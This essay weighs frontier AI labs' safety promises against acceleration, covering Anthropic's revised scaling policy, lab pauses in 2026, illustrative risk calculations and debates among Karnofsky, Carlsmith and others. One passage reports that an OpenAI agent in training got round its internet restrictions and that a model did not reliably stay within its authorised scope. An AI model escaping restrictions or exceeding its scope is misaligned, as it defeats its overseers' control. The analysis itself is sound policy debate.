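The clearest case of erosion came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote this policy, which had promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic had already loosened some of its rules. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its third level of security, and later that month it applied that level to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the dangers didn't warrant such protection, because few employees could steal a model and misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users. That may be right, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

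Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause, mainly because of the displacement argument against stopping alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds several practical difficulties:

- The capability levels proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist before they finish.
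- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned toward competitiveness.
- The highest levels may require safeguards that no company can build alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to meet them easily, and that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than weakening it through loose definitions. But the practical difficulties are weak reasons for withdrawing this one. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous is a reason for more caution. And if the necessary safeguards are impossible, a promise to stop until they exist serves its purpose by preventing development without them.

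In place of the general commitment, Anthropic made promises that depend on its competitors. The last row follows from what the others leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To do at least as well as they do, and to delay until it can |
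| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay |

The displacement argument usually assumes a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably the actual situation in 2026. Anthropic softened its position on pausing in April 2026, when it added that it may consider pausing in other cases too. The July version says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which states an intention but leaves the decision with the company.

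Critics answer that the displacement argument now undermines its own basis. A careful lab was supposed to be worth having at the frontier because it would stop when others would not. If it may carry on whenever others won't stop, it hasn't promised to act any more carefully than they do in the situation that matters most. A less careful company could also defend itself with the same argument.

Suppose that a rival would run an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careful lab 5 per cent. One percentage point of the difference comes from the lab's better everyday practice and two from its readiness to stop. If the lab will no longer stop, its advantage falls from three points to one. But this assumes that the lab would certainly have kept its promise to stop. If the chance of that was always one in four, the promise reduced the risk by only half a point, and the advantage falls from 1.5 points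 to one. Critics who always thought Anthropic would break its word therefore have less reason to regret losing the commitment, but also less reason to believe that Anthropic ever had much of an advantage.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic insider, gives some support to the lower estimate. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself. Some of them presumably took jobs there, or supported it, on that understanding.

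Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn promises to pause, and some of these companies make pausing conditional on what their competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse the change. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates Anthropic's position, because the company no longer rules out such a release but has not announced one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

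If every lab relaxes its safety practices equally, the danger grows but the careful lab keeps the same safety advantage, so the displacement argument is as strong as before. For example, if a rival's risk rises from 8 to 10 per cent and the careful lab's rises from 5 to 7, they are still three points apart.

The new policy also added a report on the risks of Anthropic's models, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. So a lab can meet goals that don't bind it, but Anthropic chose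 this goal as one it could probably reach, judged the result itself, and did not have to give up a product to meet it.

### The pauses

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute complained that they attached heavy conditions. Several companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and nobody offered to stop first. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some of their work without waiting for others to do the same.

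OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at deployment of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The September pause was probably short, because Gray Swan had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to test by the start of December.

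Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays costly and said they were a precaution, not a response to any particular danger. He has also said Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

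These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. A newly listed company delayed its products less than two weeks after its first day of trading, though no rule required it to. The pauses also weaken Anthropic's case for dropping its commitment, since two leading labs each stopped some work while their rivals carried on. But they lasted only weeks, far less than the old commitment might have required. A lab can delay for six weeks without losing its place, but keeping its place through a year's delay would be much harder.

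These pauses support the labs' reputations more than they support the displacement argument. OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, although it acted after incidents, while Anthropic's November delay was, by Amodei's account, precautionary. If both companies will stop when things go wrong, willingness to stop no longer distinguishes the careful lab from the rival it claims to displace.

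Anthropic's hope of leading by example, if it succeeds, would also shrink its safety advantage, because rivals would become safer. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Anthropic could claim some credit for making rivals safer, but it would have less reason to say that it needs to be in the lead. Mowshowitz adds that a lab can set such an example from second place.

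## How the two offsets have been netted against acceleration

A careful lab can shorten the time the world has to prepare for advanced AI, restore some of that time later by reducing the overhang, displace less careful companies, and make the remaining ones hurry. Judging whether it does more good than harm requires converting these effects to one unit and adding them up. Most published assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI weigh them by intuition. A worked example with invented figures makes it easier to see what each assessment includes and leaves out.

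### An illustrative account

Suppose that every existing company would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it were the first to build dangerous AI. A careful lab that would run a 15 per cent risk joins them and has a 25 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 15, which is 18.75 per cent. The reduction of 1.25 percentage points is the lab's credit for displacement.

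Race models suggest that a newcomer can also make everyone less careful. If the lab's entry adds 2 points to every company's risk, including its own, the total risk becomes 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 17, or 20.75 per cent. That is 0.75 points higher than if the lab had stayed out, even though the lab is safer than all its rivals. To break even, the lab would need either an 8-point safety advantage or a 40 per cent chance of being first.

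Acceleration still has to go in. Suppose that the lab's work would bring dangerous AI forward by 12 months if nobody else would have done any of it. If others would have done a fraction d of it at the same time, the lab causes 12(1 − d) months of acceleration. Multiplying by (1 − rv), as in Christiano's break-even case, gives the net loss in present months. If each of those months adds 0.25 points of risk, the whole account is:

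change in risk = 2 − 1.25 + 3(1 − d)(1 − rv)

The 2 points cover only reduced caution. If the lab also makes rivals work faster, that effect belongs in the acceleration term, and including it in both places would count it against the lab twice.

| d | r | v | Months lost now | Points of risk from acceleration | Total change in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | +3.00 | +3.75 |
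| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | +1.50 | +2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.15 | +0.60 |
| 1 | any | any | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |

The lab lowers the overall risk in only one of the eight rows, where nobody else would have done its work and late time is worth three times as much as present time. But if the race effect is 1 point instead of 2, every total falls by a point and the lab lowers the risk in five rows. Nobody can estimate the race effect to within a point, so two people who agree about everything else could still reach opposite conclusions about the same lab.

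### Where the two arguments conflict

A high displacement rate d means that the lab has caused little of the acceleration. This helps the lab's case when rv is below 1, because the acceleration is harmful, and weakens its case when rv is above 1, because the acceleration is beneficial. In the rows where r is 0.5 and v is 3, rv is 1.5, so the lab looks worse as d rises.

If others would have done all of the lab's research at the same time, the lab caused no acceleration. It also didn't change the overhang, so it can't be credited with reducing it.

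A lab whose research was entirely replaceable could still keep its displacement credit of 1.25 points. For instance, it could take a rival's place by hiring the rival's researchers and buying the chips the rival wanted, without speeding up the field as a whole.

A defender can also easily count the same rivals twice. Suppose that rivals would have done half of the lab's 12 months of work at the same time, and that nobody would ever have done the other half. Then d is 0.5, r is 0 and the world permanently loses six months. A defender who reasons that half the work would have happened anyway may set both d and r at 0.5. This reduces the calculated loss to three months, though no one has given a reason why any of the remaining work would have happened later. To claim both offsets, a defender must show that rivals would have made some of the discoveries at the same time as the lab and others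 years later.

The overhang argument usually relies on a careless rival as well. One critic complained in an online comment that the usual story includes an imaginary developer who scales up with abandon at the end, and that labs use this developer to justify doing the same. A careful lab that secured the lead could leave some of the spare hardware unused. So the stronger the displacement argument is, the less need there is to use up an overhang in advance, unless the AI itself can exploit one against its developers' wishes.

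Another participant in the debate over Christiano's estimates disliked calling overhang reduction an offset. In their view, it makes the side effects of faster progress less bad than they first appear, but an action still needs some other benefit to be net positive. That is correct whenever rv is below 1, as Christiano thought it probably was by 2023.

### Alexander's conditions

In 2023, Alexander considered the race and overhang arguments together with a third, which he called the fire alarm argument. At some point an AI may do something frightening enough that governments and scientists respond seriously. His example is an AI that murders a few people with a drone. It would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and faster progress now might lengthen the interval. This is another reason to value late time, but it still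 depends on getting some late time back.

Alexander gives no net figure, but his condition that companies and governments behave well when it matters can be added to the break-even formula. The condition affects only the benefit, because the lab loses the time however they behave years later. Suppose they behave well with probability p, and late time is worthless if they don't. A lab then breaks even only when prv equals 1, where r is the share of lost time returned and v is the value of a late month relative to a present one. If p is one half and half the lost time is returned, each late month has to be worth four present ones.

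Alexander's doubts about v came partly from alignment researchers, who told him they already had enough work to do on existing AIs and would rather understand those before the next generation came out. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This fits Christiano's view that acceleration stopped being worthwhile around the time of GPT-3. But researchers can have plenty to do at any stage, so being busy is weak evidence that a month in 2023 was as valuable as a month close to dangerous AI. The researchers also conceded that they could probably do better work with more advanced models.

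### Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's defences

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the choice in an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If everyone who shares his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies and from work on capabilities, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take all the investment and a lot of the talent. This puts d close to 1 for money and somewhat lower for people. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but thinks their staying away would do harm on balance.

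Karnofsky weighs the small acceleration against several things he thinks a company can do much better at the frontier. It can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, and a reputation for responsibility can help it recruit, which puts pressure on rivals to be responsible too. It can also tell the world how powerful models behave. None of these benefits requires displacing a rival. They assume that the race effect can be beneficial or that a lab produces useful knowledge. Much of his case therefore depends on rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices.

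He also says that ten years earlier, people like him could have slowed AI by more if they had all stayed out, but the delay would have been worth less because hardly anyone was using the time well. By 2025 he thought a slowdown would probably be good for the world. On his own view, then, each month that Anthropic takes away now does more harm than it would have then, and his defence depends on the number of months being small.

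Karnofsky gives roughly a 50% chance that things will go well even if humanity stays reckless. He doesn't say how much Anthropic changes that chance, so he provides no net figure to compare with anyone else's.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) comes closer to weighing the benefits against the harms. Joe Carlsmith wrote it when he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. He counts as benefits the actions that frontier labs are unusually well placed to take, such as doing research on the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. Against these he weighs Anthropic's contributions to the race, to shorter timelines and to risky development. He calls the company "net positive in expectation", but is less sure of this than he would like to be.

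One of his tests is to imagine today's AI industry without Anthropic, and he feels worse about that world. He warns that the test can mislead if one forgets what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. They might be making OpenAI safer, advising governments, or helping OpenAI build models faster, and the comparison changes in each case.

Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic's researchers helped to accelerate capabilities in the past, and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence at that risk. He writes that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. His case therefore depends heavily on the displacement argument, and overhang reduction isn't among the benefits he lists.

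He is also wary of any defence in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. Publishing safety research and reporting on a model's behaviour cost a company relatively little, while staying out of a profitable market for a year costs a great deal. If only the cheap actions count, the safety advantage that can be credited against acceleration is smaller than Anthropic's most ambitious promises suggest.

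Carlsmith adds that whether Anthropic does good overall doesn't settle whether he should work there, because an employee can do useful safety work even inside a harmful company. That is a reasonable way to choose a job, but it makes a respected safety researcher's decision to join weaker evidence about the company than outsiders might think.

### Scores from an online discussion

In one online discussion, a participant asked others to rate AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with the worst company at −100. Someone replied that if an average company is at −100, Anthropic is at about −75. The respondent reasoned that Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligent AI under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. They also thought it quite possible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that Anthropic does the most harm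 of all, because its greater care might make people feel safe and prevent good regulation.

These scores have no natural unit, but they can still be combined with a displacement rate. Suppose that −75 is the effect of an Anthropic dollar before counting the rival dollars it replaces. Then each dollar has a net effect of

−75 + 100d

which is zero when d is 0.75. A d between 0.3 and 0.9, the range that seemed defensible for customers, gives anything from −45 to +15. A rating that sounds like a condemnation could therefore be compatible with a net benefit. But the person who gave it had already mentioned competition, so the −75 may include Anthropic's effects on its rivals. In that case the calculation would count displacement twice, and the score simply means that Anthropic does harm.

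The participant who proposed the scale pointed out that it is biased against small companies. Any new lab adds one more competitor, however little it spends, so part of the race effect is the same at any budget. Measured per dollar, that part looks enormous when the budget is small and shrinks as the company grows, even if the total harm does not.

Another respondent refused to give figures because the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but said that all the numbers would be negative. They rated Anthropic more damaging than OpenAI because Anthropic gives people who care about existential risk strong reasons to join the race or keep quiet about it. The illustrative account omits this harm, which would matter most if those people would otherwise have persuaded governments to act.

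A critic in a separate exchange questioned whether Anthropic needs to cause so much acceleration. The critic suspected that a company with a model 25 per cent worse than the best might not be much less profitable, and thought it less than 50 per cent likely that Anthropic has to advance the frontier to do its safety research. If this is right, Anthropic could stay slightly behind the frontier, keep most of its benefits and avoid much of the acceleration. Karnofsky thinks the benefits depend on having the most powerful or most popular models. Neither offers data on how quickly customers leave a lab that falls behind, which would help settle the question.

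### A defence of the early GPT models

The commenter who told the critic of Anthropic's founders to worry less about timelines used both offsets. The commenter granted that releasing GPT-3 had clearly shortened timelines without any direct safety benefit, but thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come early than late.

The argument starts from a scenario in which OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed and nobody had scaled up language models. Other companies would eventually have scaled them up, and none of the leading ones would have cared about the risks. They would have had better chips by then, so progress would have been faster. This avoids the conflict between the two arguments because it assumes that others would have done the same work much later. On this view, the early labs did accelerate AI, but in return they reduced an overhang and took positions that less careful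 companies would otherwise have held.

The critic asked how this allows for the investment in chips that followed ChatGPT. The commenter agreed that AI hardware was further along because of the boom, but replied that earlier language models still meant a slower takeoff. That depends on how strong the boom is. Suppose that the labs bring dangerous AI forward from 2040 to 2030, and that the stock of suitable chips would have grown 1.4-fold a year from 2022 without them:

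| World | Yearly growth in chips from 2022 | Chips when dangerous AI arrives (2022 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No early labs, dangerous AI in 2040 | 1.4-fold | about 430 |
| Early labs, no effect on chips, dangerous AI in 2030 | 1.4-fold | about 15 |
| Early labs and a boom, dangerous AI in 2030 | 2-fold | about 260 |
| Early labs and a stronger boom, dangerous AI in 2030 | 2.5-fold | about 1,500 |

With these invented figures, the commenter's claim fails once the boom raises growth above about 2.1-fold a year. Even below that level, most of the benefit can disappear. In the 2-fold case, the world loses ten years before AI arrives, and there are still more than half as many chips available to it as there would have been in 2040.

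The two also disagreed about how alignment works. The commenter expected progress to come from training and studying real systems, and on that view a slow takeoff matters more than a late one. People who see alignment as mainly a theoretical problem would rather have more years, whatever AI looks like during them. Better estimates of how the labs affected timelines would not resolve this dispute, because it is about v.

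### Asking other people first

When Open Philanthropy prepared to fund better measurements of what language models could do, Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected the work to shorten timelines. She thought its benefits were greater, because it would convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and allow rules that take effect when models reach dangerous levels. Before going ahead she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (requests for proposals), reports their answers:

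| Overall view of the funding | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| Did not respond | 17 |

Cotra wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will probably take it, even when most of the others are right to think it harmful. Suppose that founding a lab would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points, and that any of five people could found it alone. They estimate the effect independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each has a 23 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the lab would reduce risk, and there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

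The survey is decent evidence that Cotra was not an outlier. Even if everyone who did not respond had opposed her, 25 of the 47 would have been in favour. She chose the sample herself, but tried to include academics, lab employees, policy experts and pessimists about alignment. Eleven of the 30 who responded said their first instinct was to feel torn.

It supports much less than a defence of frontier labs, because Cotra was asking about grants to measure what AI can do. The benefits of those grants come from information, not from overhang reduction or displacement. Oliver Habryka leaned positive. He would have objected to a $5 million training run on a wide range of game environments, but thought runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. Soares didn't know whether the funding would help. He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan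 for what to do once they found something dangerous.

### Who has to prove their case

Critics of the labs often say that the offsets need stronger evidence than the harm does. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause slows AI down directly, a first-order effect, while any later catch-up is a second-order effect, so people should start out doubting that the catch-up is larger than the slowdown. The post accepts that it sometimes is, but argues that anyone who claims this should first give the details.

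The commenter who defended the early GPT models reversed the labels and called the slowdown the second-order effect. Both sides can describe the effect they care about as direct, so neither can use the labels to show that the other has more to prove.

The incentives are a better reason for suspicion. Conjecture argued that people have much stronger incentives to advance capabilities than alignment, and so should distrust arguments that permit advancing capabilities. Shah replied that this didn't match his experience in the two alignment groups where he had worked, and he thought people had put a lot more effort into the arguments for caution. Both may be right about the people they know, since a company's founders can become very rich by advancing capabilities, while an alignment researcher may lose friends by defending faster progress.

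Karnofsky and Carlsmith are open about their own interests. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party. Several commenters urged Carlsmith to refuse shares in the company, because he might one day have to advise it to give up money for safety. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate some of the money. An Anthropic employee said that he never noticed such considerations when he argued internally for costly safety measures. Someone replied that people are often unaware of what influences them.

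This reduces how much weight outsiders should give to an insider's overall impression, though it doesn't refute a defence of Anthropic. If an insider gives figures for r, d or the race effect, with reasons, others can check them. Karnofsky and Carlsmith mostly give impressions, as do many of their critics.

Defenders of the labs answer that claims about harms and benefits should meet the same standard of evidence. Nobody has measured how much a lab accelerates AI, or how much risk an extra month removes, so estimates of the harm are guesses too. One defender went further and advised people to stop asking whether their work will advance timelines and ask only how they can reduce the risk from AI. This goes too far, because work can increase that risk by advancing timelines. But it is fair to demand equal standards for the size of the effects. The direction of the offsets is more uncertain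 than that of the acceleration, since few people doubt that frontier labs speed AI up, while r may be negative and rivals may become either more careful or less.

Consistency is also a problem for some defenders of the overhang argument. One participant in an online debate noticed that people cite overhangs against an immediate pause but seldom against responsible scaling policies, which may also require a pause that lets chips and methods accumulate. Another replied that someone can consistently oppose a pause while AI looks fairly safe and accept the same overhang once there is evidence of greater danger. That reply is logically sound, but it makes the overhang a drawback to weigh in each case, so a defender who treats it as decisive against one pause has to explain why it is acceptable in another.

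The critics also complain that many small accelerations add up. Suppose that five frontier labs each do 12 months' worth of work, and that the other four would have done 80 per cent of any one lab's work without it. Each lab can truthfully say that it brought dangerous AI forward by only 2.4 months, and those figures total 12 months. But if none of the labs had existed, AI might have arrived five years later. No lab counts the remaining four years, because each assumes that the other four would exist anyway.

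Karnofsky's exodus is a partial answer, since he imagines everyone with his views leaving together and still expects only a slight slowdown. He denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would rather slow down and each speeds up only because the others do. He says too many of them want to win. Carlsmith gives a similar reply to people who think a company should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. He says some developers would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice doesn't indicate what they would choose.

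This argument works better for 2025 than for the years when the labs began. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that around 2019 to 2021 the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all substantially more worried about AI, so each might have slowed down if the others had. 80,000 Hours quotes Karnofsky's reply that this is "directionally true", though he still thinks the effect would have been moderate. His test removes people but leaves the companies in place, so it doesn't contradict the guess that AGI would come five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped.

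Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to secretly want to slow down, and that he would be very surprised if Elon Musk did. Musk gave up nothing by supporting Amodei's essay in September 2026, and he may have had other motives, but Karnofsky's view that rivals would only cheer if Anthropic slowed down is less well supported than it was in 2025.
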